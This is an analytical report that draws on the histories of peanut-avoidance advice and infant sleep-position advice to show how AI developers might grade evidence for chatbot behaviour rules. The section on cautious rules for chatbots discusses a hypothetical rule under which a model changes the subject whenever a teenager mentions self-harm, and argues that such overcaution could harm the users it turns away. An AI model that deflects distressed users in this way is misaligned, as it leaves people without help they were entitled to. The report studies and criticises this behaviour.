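Peanut allergy can be fatal, and children rarely outgrow it. By the mid-1990s, British experts suspected that it was becoming more common. In 1996 the Committee on Toxicity, which advises the UK government on harmful substances in food, set up a working group to examine whether early exposure to peanuts led to allergy. According to the committee's *Annual Report 2008*, the group found the data inconclusive but thought that babies might become sensitised through what their mothers ate. Many children reacted the first time they were known to eat peanut, which suggested that they had been exposed to it earlier.

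In 1998 the committee issued advice "on a precautionary basis" to families with a history of allergic disease. It said mothers might wish to avoid peanuts while pregnant or breastfeeding, and to keep them out of the child's diet until age three. Tessa Jowell, a health minister, told the UK Parliament that avoidance was "a sensible, precautionary measure". In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics also advised delaying peanuts until age three, according to *Early Allergen Introduction in Delaware*.

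"May wish to" is the wording of a conditional recommendation, which suits weak evidence. But *Recent Advances in Management of Pediatric Food Allergy* quotes the British advice as saying that infants with a family history "should avoid peanuts until 3 years". This advice about infants was worded more firmly, and it was the part that later proved harmful.

### From doubt to a trial

Doubts grew when researchers compared Jewish schoolchildren in Britain and Israel. *Research Advancements in Peanut Proteins, Their Allergenic Potentials* reports that 1.85% of the British children had peanut allergy (73 of 3,943), compared with 0.17% of the Israeli children (8 of 4,657). Israeli infants ate a median of 7.1 g of peanut protein a month, mostly in snacks, while British infants typically ate none. The two countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison could not show that eating peanuts prevented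 allergy, but it did cast doubt on the idea that eating them caused it.

In 2007 Britain's Food Standards Agency commissioned a review of the research published since 1998. In December 2008 the agency's board concluded that the evidence no longer supported the advice to avoid peanuts, as Nutrition Insight reported in *Agency's board recommends peanut advice is revised* (2008). The government withdrew the advice the next year, years before there was a trial result. A review of existing studies was enough to end the advice, but not to justify telling parents to do the opposite.

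*Randomized Trial of Peanut Consumption in Infants at Risk for Peanut Allergy* (Du Toit, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) describes the LEAP trial (Learning Early About Peanut Allergy). The researchers recruited 640 British infants aged 4 to 10 months who had severe eczema, egg allergy or both. They first pricked each infant's skin with peanut extract and separated those with no reaction from those with a small raised bump of 1 to 4 mm. Within each group, they randomly assigned infants either to avoid peanut until the age of five or to eat at least 6 g of peanut protein a week, usually as a puffed maize snack called Bamba. At five, nearly all the children ate peanut under supervision to test whether they were allergic.

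| Skin test at the start | Children analysed | Allergic at five: avoided peanut | Allergic at five: ate peanut | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reaction | 530 | 13.7% | 1.9% | 11.8 (3.4 to 20.3) |
| Small reaction | 98 | 35.3% | 10.6% | 24.7 (4.9 to 43.3) |

*Consensus communication on early peanut introduction and the prevention of peanut allergy* reports that early peanut prevented one allergy for every 8.5 infants in the first group and one for every four in the second. These results count as peanut eaters seven infants who had to avoid peanut after reacting to their first serving, so they slightly understate the benefit for infants who could eat it. Parents knew whether their child was assigned to eat or avoid peanut, but that could hardly change the result of a supervised food test. Nobody died, and serious adverse events were about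 as common among infants assigned to eat peanut as among those assigned to avoid it. The researchers excluded 76 infants with larger skin reactions because they were probably already allergic, so the trial has no data on them.

The working group's observation about first reactions was probably accurate, but it has another explanation. Infants can be exposed to peanut through their skin, especially if they have eczema, and *Early Allergen Introduction in Delaware* suggests that skin exposure promotes allergy while eating promotes tolerance. Parents who avoid feeding a baby peanut cannot easily keep it out of the house. Dust from the children's beds contained a little peanut even in the avoidance group.

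### Allergy rates since the advice changed

In 2017 an expert panel convened by the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases reversed the old advice and recommended peanut from as early as 4 to 6 months for infants with severe eczema or egg allergy. It urged doctors to consider an allergy test first. Using GRADE, the panel rated this evidence moderate because it came mainly from one unblinded trial, LEAP. For infants with milder eczema, whom LEAP had not targeted, it rated the evidence low and made only a weak recommendation. An update in 2021 added egg and other allergenic foods, according to Allergic Living's *Early Peanut Introduction Linked to Drop in Child Food Allergies* (2025).

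Gabryszewski, Dudley and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Early Food Introduction and Patterns of Food Allergy*, looked for an effect in the health records of American children under three. Doctors had diagnosed peanut allergy in 0.79% of those who entered the study between 2012 and 2014, 0.53% of those who entered between 2015 and 2017, and 0.45% of those who entered between 2017 and 2019.

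The size of the fall is encouraging, but the new advice may not explain all of it. Doctors may also have become more careful about diagnosing allergies, for example. Diagnoses of milk allergy fell from 0.38% to 0.21%, a proportional drop about as large as the one for peanut, although the 2017 guidelines concerned peanut. Egg allergy barely changed. According to a commentary quoted by HCPLive (2025), the participating practices may not represent the whole country, and studies that confirm allergies with food tests are needed.

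Another study, *Rising trends in infant ER encounters for food-induced allergic reactions*, found that more infants were being taken to emergency rooms with allergic reactions to food. This could be consistent with the fall in diagnoses. If babies first eat peanut and egg at five months instead of two years, more of their first reactions will happen in infancy, even if fewer children have allergies overall. The additional emergency visits are still a drawback of the new advice, and a count of diagnoses would not include them.

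### Why parents laid infants on their fronts

Sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS) is a baby's sudden death before the age of one that remains unexplained after a full investigation. In 1944 Abramson, a pathologist in New York State, noticed that two-thirds of infants thought to have suffocated lay face down, which was not how most infants slept at the time. A short campaign against face-down sleeping followed. *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues, 2005) describes what happened after that campaign.

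In 1945 a paediatrician called Woolley covered babies' faces with blankets and found that the oxygen in the air they breathed fell only when he added a rubber sheet. He also objected that talk of suffocation made parents feel guilty. He measured oxygen, a surrogate outcome, and ruled out only one way that sleeping position might kill a baby.

Benjamin Spock, the American author of a hugely popular guide for parents, recommended that babies sleep on their backs in his 1955 edition and on their fronts in 1956. He later explained that a baby on its back was more likely to choke on vomit and might develop a flattened head. He was right about the flattened head, but Gilbert and colleagues found no clear evidence for the choking claim, which many other writers repeated. A substantial share of the 83 childcare texts they examined favoured front sleeping between 1954 and 1988.

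Meanwhile, evidence against front sleeping was accumulating from case-control studies, which compared the sleeping positions of infants who had died of SIDS with those of similar healthy infants. Carpenter published one from London in 1965, and Froggatt published one from Northern Ireland in 1970. Gilbert and colleagues later combined the two and found that infants who slept on their fronts had 2.93 times the odds of SIDS of those who slept on their backs (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 7.47).

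Nobody combined the early studies of sleeping position at the time. Froggatt doubted his own result because it was statistically significant for the infants' usual position but not for the position in which parents found them. Bergman reported that 85% of American SIDS victims lay on their fronts and claimed that this was normal for the community, but gave no figures for healthy infants. No study of sleeping position appeared between 1970 and 1986, although several teams had collected the data. More studies followed from Europe, Australasia and Hong Kong, according to the Lullaby Trust's *Sleeping Position* (2026).

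A version of healthy-user bias also made front sleeping look safer than it was. When experts recommended it, families at low risk of SIDS for other reasons were more likely to follow the advice. In studies from before the advice changed, infants who slept on their fronts had 2.95 times the odds of SIDS of those who slept on their backs. In later studies, after the low-risk families had switched to back sleeping, the odds ratio was 6.91. The same kind of bias made hormone therapy look effective as a preventive treatment when it was not.

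### Counting the avoidable deaths

Gilbert and colleagues argue that a systematic review could have revealed the danger from 1970. They estimate that this might have prevented more than 10,000 deaths in the UK and at least 50,000 in the rest of Europe, the United States and Australasia.

Gilbert and colleagues based the British figure on the year after the government's "Back to Sleep" campaign of November 1991, when 0.6 infants per 1,000 live births in England and Wales died of SIDS after their first month. They assumed that better advice would have produced the same rate in every year from 1974 to 1991, and counted the deaths above that rate. The total was 11,000, or nearly 12 a week. They call this a crude estimate. It assumes that sleeping position explains the whole difference and that parents in 1974 would have responded as quickly as parents did in 1991.

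The date of 1970 is also optimistic, because a reviewer then would have needed to choose the right comparison and write to Carpenter for data. Carpenter did not publish separate results for the back, side and front until 1972, and then only as a chart, so Gilbert and colleagues had to get the exact numbers from him. When they compared the front with all other positions combined, which Carpenter's 1965 paper would have allowed, the difference did not become statistically significant until 1986. Gilbert and colleagues still argue persuasively that a review in the early 1970s should at least have prompted other researchers to publish their data. A delay of five years instead of 16 would have saved many lives.

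No randomised trial preceded the change in advice, and one would have been very difficult. If 2 in every 1,000 infants who slept on their fronts died, compared with 1 in every 1,000 who slept on their backs, a trial would need about 23,500 infants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By the late 1980s it would also have been hard to justify assigning any infant to sleep on their front.

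The campaigns provided better evidence than the case-control studies had. SIDS fell by 50% to 70% in many countries as parents stopped laying infants on their fronts. *Nonsupine Sleep Position Among US Infants* (Ding, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reports that a fifth of American mothers still do not lay their infants on their backs, and that about 3,500 American infants die in their sleep each year from SIDS and related causes.

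### Rating the evidence before each reversal

The ratings below are this report's own illustration of what a GRADE panel might have concluded at the time.

| Question | Evidence | Certainty | Reasonable advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does avoiding peanut prevent allergy? (1998) | Inconclusive observational data and a theory | Very low: risk of bias, and indirectness because much of it concerned mothers' diets | No advice to avoid peanut, or a conditional recommendation at most |
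| Does eating peanut early prevent allergy? (2014) | Comparison of Britain and Israel | Very low: risk of bias, because the countries differ in other ways | Let parents choose, and run a trial |
| Does front sleeping cause SIDS? (1970) | Two case-control studies | Very low: risk of bias and imprecision | Stop recommending the front |
| Does front sleeping cause SIDS? (1991) | Case-control studies from many countries | Low: a large effect roughly offsets the risk of bias | Strongly recommend against the front |

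The tenfold difference between Britain and Israel is large enough to raise a rating under GRADE's rules, but panels should rarely raise one when the studies have serious flaws. The same objection applies to the 1991 rating, and a strict panel might have chosen "very low". But the most obvious bias in the 1991 evidence had obscured the harm, which is a reason to trust the finding more.

Experts who use GRADE have assessed the sleep evidence very differently. Schünemann and colleagues use it as an example of an effect large enough to raise certainty, with front sleepers having 4.1 times the odds of SIDS. WHO (2022) recommends back sleeping but rates the evidence as very low certainty. That rating is based on *Effect of sleep position in term healthy newborns*, in which Priyadarshi, Balachander and Sankar (2022) judged 46 of 48 observational studies to be at serious risk of bias.

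The estimated effect also depends on which positions are compared. Priyadarshi and colleagues compared the back with the front and side together and found an odds ratio of 0.51, just short of the halving that counts as large under GRADE. Against the front alone, the odds ratio was 0.31. WHO's panel also considered the fall in deaths after the campaigns. The known downsides of back sleeping are modest. Infants who sleep on their backs are more likely to have a flattened head and are slower to develop some movements at six months, but show no clear difference in movement at 18 months.

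A panel could have used GRADE's exception for catastrophic harm to recommend strongly against front sleeping, because laying a baby on its back was easy and no good evidence suggested that it was dangerous. It would have been a mistake for the committee to use the same exception against peanuts in 1998. Allergic reactions can kill, but nobody knew whether eating peanut or avoiding it led to more allergies, and the severity of an outcome is no reason to prefer one choice when either might cause it.

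### Cautious rules for chatbots

Avoidance is an intervention, and a panel should list its possible harms as it would for a drug. Suppose a developer required its model to change the subject whenever a teenager mentioned self-harm. The rule would look cautious, and nobody could point to a harmful sentence the model had written. But if teenagers who can talk openly are more likely to seek help, the rule would produce the harm it was meant to prevent. The PICO for this rule would have to include outcomes for teenagers the model turns away, and the developer would need to follow them up as carefully as those who keep talking.

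Between 1970 and 1986, several teams held unpublished data on infant sleeping position. AI developers also share little, and several may each have a small, inconclusive experiment on the same kind of rule. An independent group could combine these experiments and update the result whenever a new one appeared, as Gilbert and colleagues did retrospectively for the sleeping position studies. This would cost far less than a new trial, and it might show that a trial was unnecessary or that a rule was already doing harm.

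For outcomes as rare as suicide, case-control studies may be more practical than trials, even for a company with a billion users. Researchers could compare the conversations of users who later came to serious harm with those of similar users who did not, to see whether the model behaved differently. The second group is essential because transcripts in lawsuits may show a model agreeing with a despairing user, but not how often it agreed with users who recovered. A developer who drew conclusions from the transcripts alone would repeat Bergman's mistake. The researchers would need users' consent or carefully protected links to health records.

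## Deciding whether to adopt a framework, test it or wait

An AI developer choosing a rule for its model can act too early on weak evidence or wait too long. Both mistakes have been made in health advice for infants. Some British families kept peanuts from their infants because experts acted on a guess. Other infants died in their sleep when their parents could have been warned, had anyone combined the existing studies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on advanced AI, calls the same problem in public policy an "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

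Bengio and colleagues do not recommend policies, but other researchers have argued about whether acting too early or waiting too long is the greater danger. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, argue that evidence of risk should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, answer that too high a standard makes evidence harder to obtain and gives companies a respectable excuse for delay. The two camps are closer than these arguments suggest, since Bommasani and Casper both belong to the group that wrote Bengio's report.

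These arguments are about laws. A developer can change a model far faster than a parliament can change a law, so some of the arguments are weaker when applied to model behaviour policies and others are stronger.

### The argument for acting on expert judgement

The case for adopting what experts recommend now has four premises:

1. A model has to answer a distressed user somehow, so waiting means keeping its present behaviour, which may have no better evidence behind it.
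2. People come to harm while researchers collect data.
3. Clinicians' judgement is more likely to be right than whatever the model does by default.
4. A developer can withdraw a rule that turns out to be wrong.

The fact that the model has to answer somehow doesn't support the new rule in particular. The developer has at least seen the present behaviour in a very large number of conversations and would probably have noticed gross failures, but it has no such experience with the new rule.

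Urgency is a better reason to start a test this month than to adopt the new rule untested. If a million people a week are in danger, a harmful rule will reach all of them too.

How far clinicians' judgement can be trusted depends on the kind of rule. Clinicians can be trusted to reject a reply that plays along with a user's belief that they have magical powers. They were much less reliable about debriefing and no-suicide contracts, which many of them sincerely supported. Medicine still often relies on expert opinion, though this doesn't show that the opinions are right. *Utilization of expert opinion in infectious diseases clinical guidelines* examined 32 guidelines that allowed expert opinion, and found that 448 of their 1,465 recommendations rested on it or on a level of evidence that included it.

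A safety rule is technically easy to withdraw but hard to withdraw in practice, because staff have written tests for it and nobody wants to be blamed if someone dies soon after its removal. British officials took more than ten years to withdraw their advice on peanuts. Withdrawing a rule also can't undo some of its effects, such as a police visit to a user whom the developer referred.

### The argument for waiting

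| Premise | Best objection |
|---|---|
| A framework made for clinics may fail in a chatbot | The model's present behaviour may fail too, and often nobody has tested that either |
| A mistaken rule reaches millions of people at once | A developer can give the rule to a few users first |
| Better evidence will arrive | Somebody has to produce it, and the developers hold most of the data |
| Waiting costs less than a mistake | This depends on the rule, and the people harmed by waiting are harder to see |

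England's NICE once told its committees not to recommend an intervention without enough evidence for a clear decision. According to *Justice, Transparency and the Guiding Principles*, NICE has since relaxed its standard for enough evidence, which gives patients faster access to new medicines but leaves NICE less confident about what those medicines will do.

Waiting can be valuable. *A Decision Rule for Determining the Optimal Transplant Listing Window* explains why a doctor might delay listing a patient for a transplant. The doctor can list the patient later but cannot reverse the operation, and may learn something useful in the meantime if they keep examining the patient. Similarly, a developer that postpones a rule will learn from the delay only if it collects evidence while it waits.

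This is why the premise that better evidence will arrive seems the weakest of the four. Casper and colleagues argue that it may not, because companies disclose selectively, researchers tend to study what is easy to measure, and industries have used calls for more research to delay regulation. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who later said that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". Green overstates the point, since the demand for proof also ended debriefing. But a company that profits from its model's present behaviour can always delay changing it by asking for another study.

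Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it, for example by requiring them to report incidents. They argue that poor evidence can justify postponing a ban but is a reason to introduce reporting duties immediately, because those duties produce evidence. A developer could apply this to its own rules by leaving the model's response to delusions unchanged for now and starting to ask consenting users how they fared.

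The proposal does not fully carry over to model behaviour policies. Casper and colleagues regard the downside of one such duty, registering large models with the government, as a little unnecessary paperwork. But finding out what happens to suicidal users means contacting them or linking their conversations to other records, which some users would rightly see as a downside.

### A calculation

Both arguments treat the decision as a choice between adopting a rule and waiting. An invented example shows how much a developer can gain by testing. Suppose a rule has a 60% chance of producing 10 units of benefit a month and a 40% chance of causing 8 units of harm a month, compared with the model's present behaviour. The developer is planning 12 months ahead, and a three-month test would settle whether the rule works.

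The rule's expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8 units a month. The developer's choices then compare as follows:

- Adopt without checking: 12 × 2.8 = 33.6
- Wait without testing: 0
- Test on a few users, then adopt if the rule works: 9 × 0.6 × 10 = 54
- Test on half of all users, then adopt if it works: 54 + 3 × ½ × 2.8 = 58.2

Testing on a few users gives up three months of a rule that is probably good, a loss of 8.4 units, but it lets the developer avoid a 40% chance of nine months of harm, a gain of 28.8 units. Testing on half of all users does better still, because the rule's expected benefit outweighs its expected harm even before the results are known.

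By the same reasoning, the developer could do even better by applying the rule to nearly everyone and withholding it from a small comparison group for three months, which yields 54 + 3 × 2.8 = 62.4. Health economists call this "approval with research", and they use "only in research" for delaying a decision until the data are in, according to *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data*.

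The example also shows the most a test could be worth. A developer that knew the answer on the first day would expect 12 × 0.6 × 10 = 72 units, or 38.4 more than if it adopted the framework without testing it. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care* calls this difference the expected value of perfect information and explains that no research on a decision is worth more.

### When the order changes

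The next table changes one assumption at a time. In the row on lasting harm, everyone exposed to a bad rule continues to suffer harm for the rest of the year, even after the developer withdraws the rule.

| Assumption | Adopt without checking | Test on a few | Test on half | Adopt, withhold from a few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 33.6 | 54 | 58.2 | 62.4 |
| Harm of 2 units a month | 62.4 | 54 | 61.8 | 69.6 |
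| Harm of 20 units a month | −24 | 54 | 51 | 48 |
| Lasting harm | 33.6 | 54 | 43.8 | 33.6 |
| Test is right 80% of the time | 33.6 | 37.4 | 41.6 | 45.8 |
| Test approves every rule | 33.6 | 25.2 | 29.4 | 33.6 |

If the possible harm is mild, adopting a rule at once is better than testing it on a few users and slightly better than testing it on half. If the harm is severe or lasting, as few people as possible should get the rule before the test results are in. With lasting harm, adopting the rule and studying it afterwards is no better than adopting it and never checking, because the harm has already happened.

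A test that every rule passes is worse than no test if the developer delays adoption to run it. A compliance score could easily have this flaw, because a harmful rule would pass if the model followed it well.

The choice also depends on how confident the developer is that the rule works. With the original benefit and harm, adopting the rule without checking is better than testing it on a few users only if the developer is more than 76% sure, and better than testing it on half of users only if the developer is more than 85% sure. Few of the frameworks in the preceding cases deserve that much confidence when a chatbot applies them.

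Tests also cost money and take staff time. *Population-level intervention and information collection in dynamic healthcare policy* describes a model by McCardle in which gathering information has a cost, and the best policy is to adopt a technology above an upper threshold, reject it below a lower one and collect information in between. If the test on a few users cost 9 units, a developer choosing between that test, adoption and rejection should reject the rule when its chance of working is below 10%, adopt it above 69% and test it in between.

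*Decision uncertainty and value of further research* applies the same considerations to a technique for repairing complex aneurysms of the aorta, the body's main artery. There were no randomised trials, and surgeons cannot reverse the operation. Because few patients need the procedure, perfect information would have been worth only about £11 million across the UK. A large and lengthy trial would have cost more than that. But most of the uncertainty concerned deaths around the time of surgery, which a trial with short follow-up could measure, so the assessment favoured "only in research", meaning that patients would have the procedure only as part of a study. AI developers, by contrast, have plenty of users, but the outcomes that matter may take months to appear.

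### From a recommendation to a rule

GRADE panels make strong and conditional recommendations, and occasionally recommend using an intervention only in research. *GRADE guidelines: 14* (Andrews, Guyatt and colleagues, 2013) discusses the last option for promising interventions with appreciable harms or costs and too little evidence of benefit. A panel may not want to recommend against such an intervention, because that could discourage the studies needed to test it.

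The three conclusions correspond to three forms that a rule for a model can take.

| Panel's conclusion | Form of the rule | What the developer should measure |
|---|---|---|
| Strong recommendation | Fixed rule | Whether the model complies, and any unexpected harm |
| Conditional recommendation | Default that the model can depart from when the user's situation or wishes call for it | What happens to users, in a randomised comparison if possible |
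| Only in research | Trial with a limited number of consenting users | What happens to users, with an end date and a rule for stopping early |

The last column matters because not every recommendation should be used to measure quality. Andrews and colleagues write that health authorities can judge hospitals by whether they follow a strong recommendation, since nearly every patient should get the treatment. Good doctors will sometimes depart from a conditional recommendation, so authorities should at most check whether doctors informed patients and helped them choose.

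OpenAI's published compliance scores include a single percentage for mental health, which combines rules that almost nobody disputes with rules on which specialists disagree. A model that departs from a conditional default for a good reason would lose marks, and training on those marks would gradually turn the default into a fixed rule. Developers could avoid this by scoring the two kinds of rule separately.

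A developer also has more choices than a guideline panel. *The GRADE Evidence to Decision (EtD) framework* (Moberg, Oxman and colleagues, 2018) points out that people who make decisions, rather than recommendations, cannot decide "conditionally". They can implement an option fully, implement it and evaluate its impact, pilot it, limit it to some settings, reject it or postpone the decision. In one of the paper's examples, a WHO panel considered women's groups that meet to solve problems around pregnancy and birth. The certainty of the evidence was low, so the panel made a conditional recommendation for rural areas with poor access to health services and asked for continued monitoring.

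Postponing a decision needs reasons too. *An interpretive review of consensus statements on clinical guideline development* reports that, when evidence is insufficient, the US Preventive Services Task Force tells decision-makers how much suffering the problem causes, the possible harms of acting and of doing nothing, the costs, and what practitioners currently do. A developer that decided to wait could publish the same kinds of information.

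### Proposals to grade evidence for AI policy

No published proposal appears to grade the evidence behind rules for how models behave. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) cites GRADE as an example of how credible evidence is identified in public health. In AI policy, he finds only early efforts to synthesise evidence and no established process for reaching scientific consensus. He wants NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, to start one.

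Two proposals assess policies rather than the evidence behind them. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) scores a country's policies on 25 criteria, such as whether an institution is responsible for carrying them out. It warns that a high score for measurable objectives is not evidence that a policy caused an outcome. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) offers a systematic way to compare governance proposals and show their trade-offs. A regulator could use either to find gaps in a law on chatbots, but neither would show whether referring users to the police saves lives.

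### An adoption record

A developer could fill the gap by keeping a one-page record for each borrowed rule, made up mostly of elements that GRADE panels already use. The example below, created for this report, is an imaginary developer's record for the rule that a model should plainly contradict an apparent delusion in its first reply.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | For users who describe apparent delusions, does a plain contradiction in the first reply lead to better outcomes than a reply that acknowledges the fear and takes no position? |
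| Borrowed element | The questioning of beliefs in cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis |
| Certainty | Very low |
| Indirectness | Therapists question beliefs over months, after building trust. The trials did not compare first replies, and no model took part |
| Values | Avoiding any appearance of agreement matters more than keeping the user in the conversation |
| Strength | Conditional, in favour of contradiction. The model may stop contradicting if the user becomes more certain or more distressed |
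| Dissent | Two of nine panel members preferred the neutral reply because a contradiction may lead people to search for evidence that they are right |
| Conflicts of interest | The developer may find a contradiction easier to defend in court. One panel member helped write the present rule and did not vote |
| Review date | Six months after adoption, or when a new default model replaces the present one |
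| Finding that would cancel the rule | In a randomised comparison, the share of users who have sought care a week later is at least 5 percentage points lower with contradiction |

The entry on values records judgements that can reverse a recommendation. Andrews and colleagues describe two panels that used the same trial to choose between aspirin and clopidogrel, a more expensive drug that also prevents clots. The stroke panel chose clopidogrel because it cared more about a small reduction in strokes than about cost. The panel on diseased arteries in the limbs chose aspirin because it gave more weight to avoiding large expenditures. Each panel stated its values, so a doctor can see why they disagreed. Developers with opposite rules on delusions may also agree about the evidence, but outsiders can't tell unless the developers state their values too.

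The entry on certainty should state the basis for any expert opinion. Half of the 32 infectious disease guidelines used grading systems that put expert opinion at the same level as weak studies, so readers could not tell the two apart. *The Semmelweis Framework*, published in July 2026, distinguishes several bases for expert opinion, including clinical experience, reasoning about mechanisms, indirect evidence and very low-certainty evidence. In the example, the belief that users may mistake a neutral reply for agreement rests on reasoning about a mechanism. A developer could test it by asking users what they thought the model believed.

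Some dispute that opinion and evidence can be separated. Schünemann and colleagues count observations that a panel collects systematically from its members as expert evidence, but *Defining expert opinion in clinical guidelines*, a study of manuals from 98 scientific societies, still classes them as a form of expert opinion. Whether the record lists the observations matters more than what they are called.

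The cancelling finding is the part most likely to change what a developer does. If staff set its threshold before they see the data, they can't later dismiss a bad result as too small to matter. The threshold also determines the size of the trial. If about 30% of users seek care after the neutral reply, the developer would need roughly 1,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 5 percentage points. Some people with delusions can't give informed consent, so an ethics committee would have to decide who could take part.

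### Conflicts of interest and dissent

A conflict of interest arises when a secondary interest, such as money or reputation, could distort a professional's judgement. The Guidelines International Network, an association of guideline developers, expects panels to disclose direct financial interests and indirect ones publicly, where they are easy to find. *The ARIA® guidelines and the EUFOREA non-evidence-based algorithm cannot be compared* quotes that principle to criticise a group that had not listed its authors' interests.

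Many guideline panels do not disclose conflicts of interest. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* cites a study of more than 200 American guidelines, half of which gave no information about funding or their authors' financial conflicts. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* found that conflicts were common among Danish guideline authors, who very rarely disclosed them. It is less clear how much these conflicts change the advice. *Reporting of conflicts of interest and of sponsorship of guidelines in anaesthesiology* notes that researchers had shown that sponsors influence the conclusions of clinical trials but had not formally shown the same for guideline recommendations.

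Casper and colleagues report that five of the 17 authors who called for a high evidentiary standard in AI policy had industry ties that their article did not mention. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI companies. In October 2024 the authors added a note that some of them had unlisted affiliations, without saying which. Their argument should still be judged on its merits, but a legislator who reads a call for caution about regulation would want to know that some of its authors work for companies the regulation would affect.

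Conflicts of interest are unavoidable when a developer writes rules for its own product. Moberg and colleagues advise panels to reassess them for each question, because a member may have a conflict on one but not another. Their remedies range from declaring an interest to leaving the discussion. For example, a psychologist who founded a safety-planning app could tell a panel how people use it, but should not vote on whether the model recommends the app.

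The record should also include disagreements. Bommasani explains that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reaches conclusions through repeated discussion rather than votes. When its authors can't agree, they use standard terms for degrees of likelihood, and they may describe alternative interpretations or attach dissenting comments. OpenAI has published how often its clinicians agreed about answers, but not why some disagreed. Those reasons would show other developers which questions most need a trial.

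### Review dates and triggers

Some medical panels keep their guidelines permanently under review. Staff frequently search for new studies for these "living" guidelines and update a recommendation when one of the panel's pre-agreed triggers occurs. *What could health technology assessment learn from living clinical practice guidelines?* reports daily searches for covid-19 guidelines at the height of the pandemic and searches every three months for stroke guidelines.

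*Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* lists typical triggers, including a directly relevant study, a substantial change in the law and a significant safety warning about a drug. Developers could use close equivalents, but they would also need to treat the release of a new model as a trigger. Medicine rarely needs a trigger like this because a drug stays the same after its trial. A new model may follow the same rule in a different tone, or may no longer have the fault that the rule was meant to correct.

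According to *How frequently should “living” guidelines be updated?*, living guidelines suit topics that are important, have uncertain evidence and are likely to attract new studies. Emotional reliance on chatbots meets all three criteria, but the evidence for the rule against mocking people in distress is hardly in question, so that rule doesn't need this much attention.

### Changing a rule after a single event

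People often demand a new rule after a death or an attack, as they demanded earlier reports to the police after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. A single event is usually weaker evidence about a rule than it seems.

Suppose a good referral rule still misses an average of one attack a year, and a poor rule misses two. If attacks happen independently, the chance of at least one missed attack in a year is 63% under the good rule and 86% under the poor one. A developer that was 60% sure its rule was good, and then learned of a missed attack, should now be about 52% sure:

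(0.6 × 0.63) ÷ (0.6 × 0.63 + 0.4 × 0.86) ≈ 0.52

That drop is a good reason to review the rule, but a weak reason to replace it.

A developer should not conclude from a lack of incidents that its rule on violent threats is sound. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful launches made engineers more willing to neglect warnings before the tenth killed its crew.

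The details of an event can be more informative than the fact that it happened. If a transcript shows that the model broke its own rule, or that a banned user opened another account, the developer has found a fault that it can fix the same day without a trial. It does need a trial before lowering a threshold, because the transcript of one attack contains no information about the harmless users whom the lower threshold would also catch.

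If political pressure still forces a developer to act within days, it could adopt the new rule with an expiry date, perhaps 90 days away, and renew it only after completing an adoption record. Whoever wanted to keep the rule would then have to justify it.

### Objections

Living guidelines are expensive because they need software, information specialists and methodologists. *Developing the Society of Obstetric Medicine Australia and New Zealand (SOMANZ) Hypertension* describes a group that expected to update some of its recommendations within two years and would ideally have used a living approach, but lacked the sustained funding. The largest AI developers can afford this approach, but a small company that builds a companion app might not be able to. The small company could reuse a larger developer's published records and reconsider only the entries on indirectness and values. Even a large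 developer should probably begin with the rules that affect the most people and that specialists disagree about most.

By the time a trial ends, the model it tested may be obsolete. Suppose that, in the original calculation, a new model makes the result useless after five months instead of 12. Adopting without checking then yields 14 units and testing on a few users yields 12, so obsolescence is a good reason to avoid slow, small tests. Testing on half of all users still yields 16.2 units. Findings about people should also last longer than findings about a model. For example, whether a frightened person resents being contradicted probably doesn't depend much on which version of ChatGPT contradicts them.

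Numbers like these are falsely precise, because nobody knows that a rule has a 60% chance of working. "Units of benefit" also hide hard choices, such as how many unwanted police visits are acceptable to prevent one assault. The numbers should not decide anything alone. They are more useful for working out how sure a developer must be to justify skipping testing, since the developer can then be asked whether it is really more than 85% sure. GRADE's four levels are vaguer, so they are harder to mistake for measurements, but people can mistake "very low" for a verdict against a rule.

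**Legal exposure** may be the objection that matters most to companies. An adoption record that rates the evidence for a suicide rule as "very low" would help a lawyer suing the developer. Casper and colleagues quote legal guidance that warns companies about putting dangers in writing. They cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, an American case about a car's fuel tank, as one that a company lost after discussing risks in internal documents. They conclude that companies will tend not to write such documents unless the law requires them.

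A record could also help a developer in court by showing that the developer considered alternatives and set a date for review. But no company can count on a jury seeing it that way, and the first developer to publish honest ratings would take a risk that its competitors avoided. Casper and colleagues propose requiring every developer of advanced AI to document its risks and how it manages them, which would let courts compare companies' documents. If that duty covered adoption records, a developer would look worse for having no record than for having a frank one. California's SB 243 already requires chatbot operators to publish their protocols for responding to suicidal users, and legislators could extend that duty to the evidence behind each protocol.
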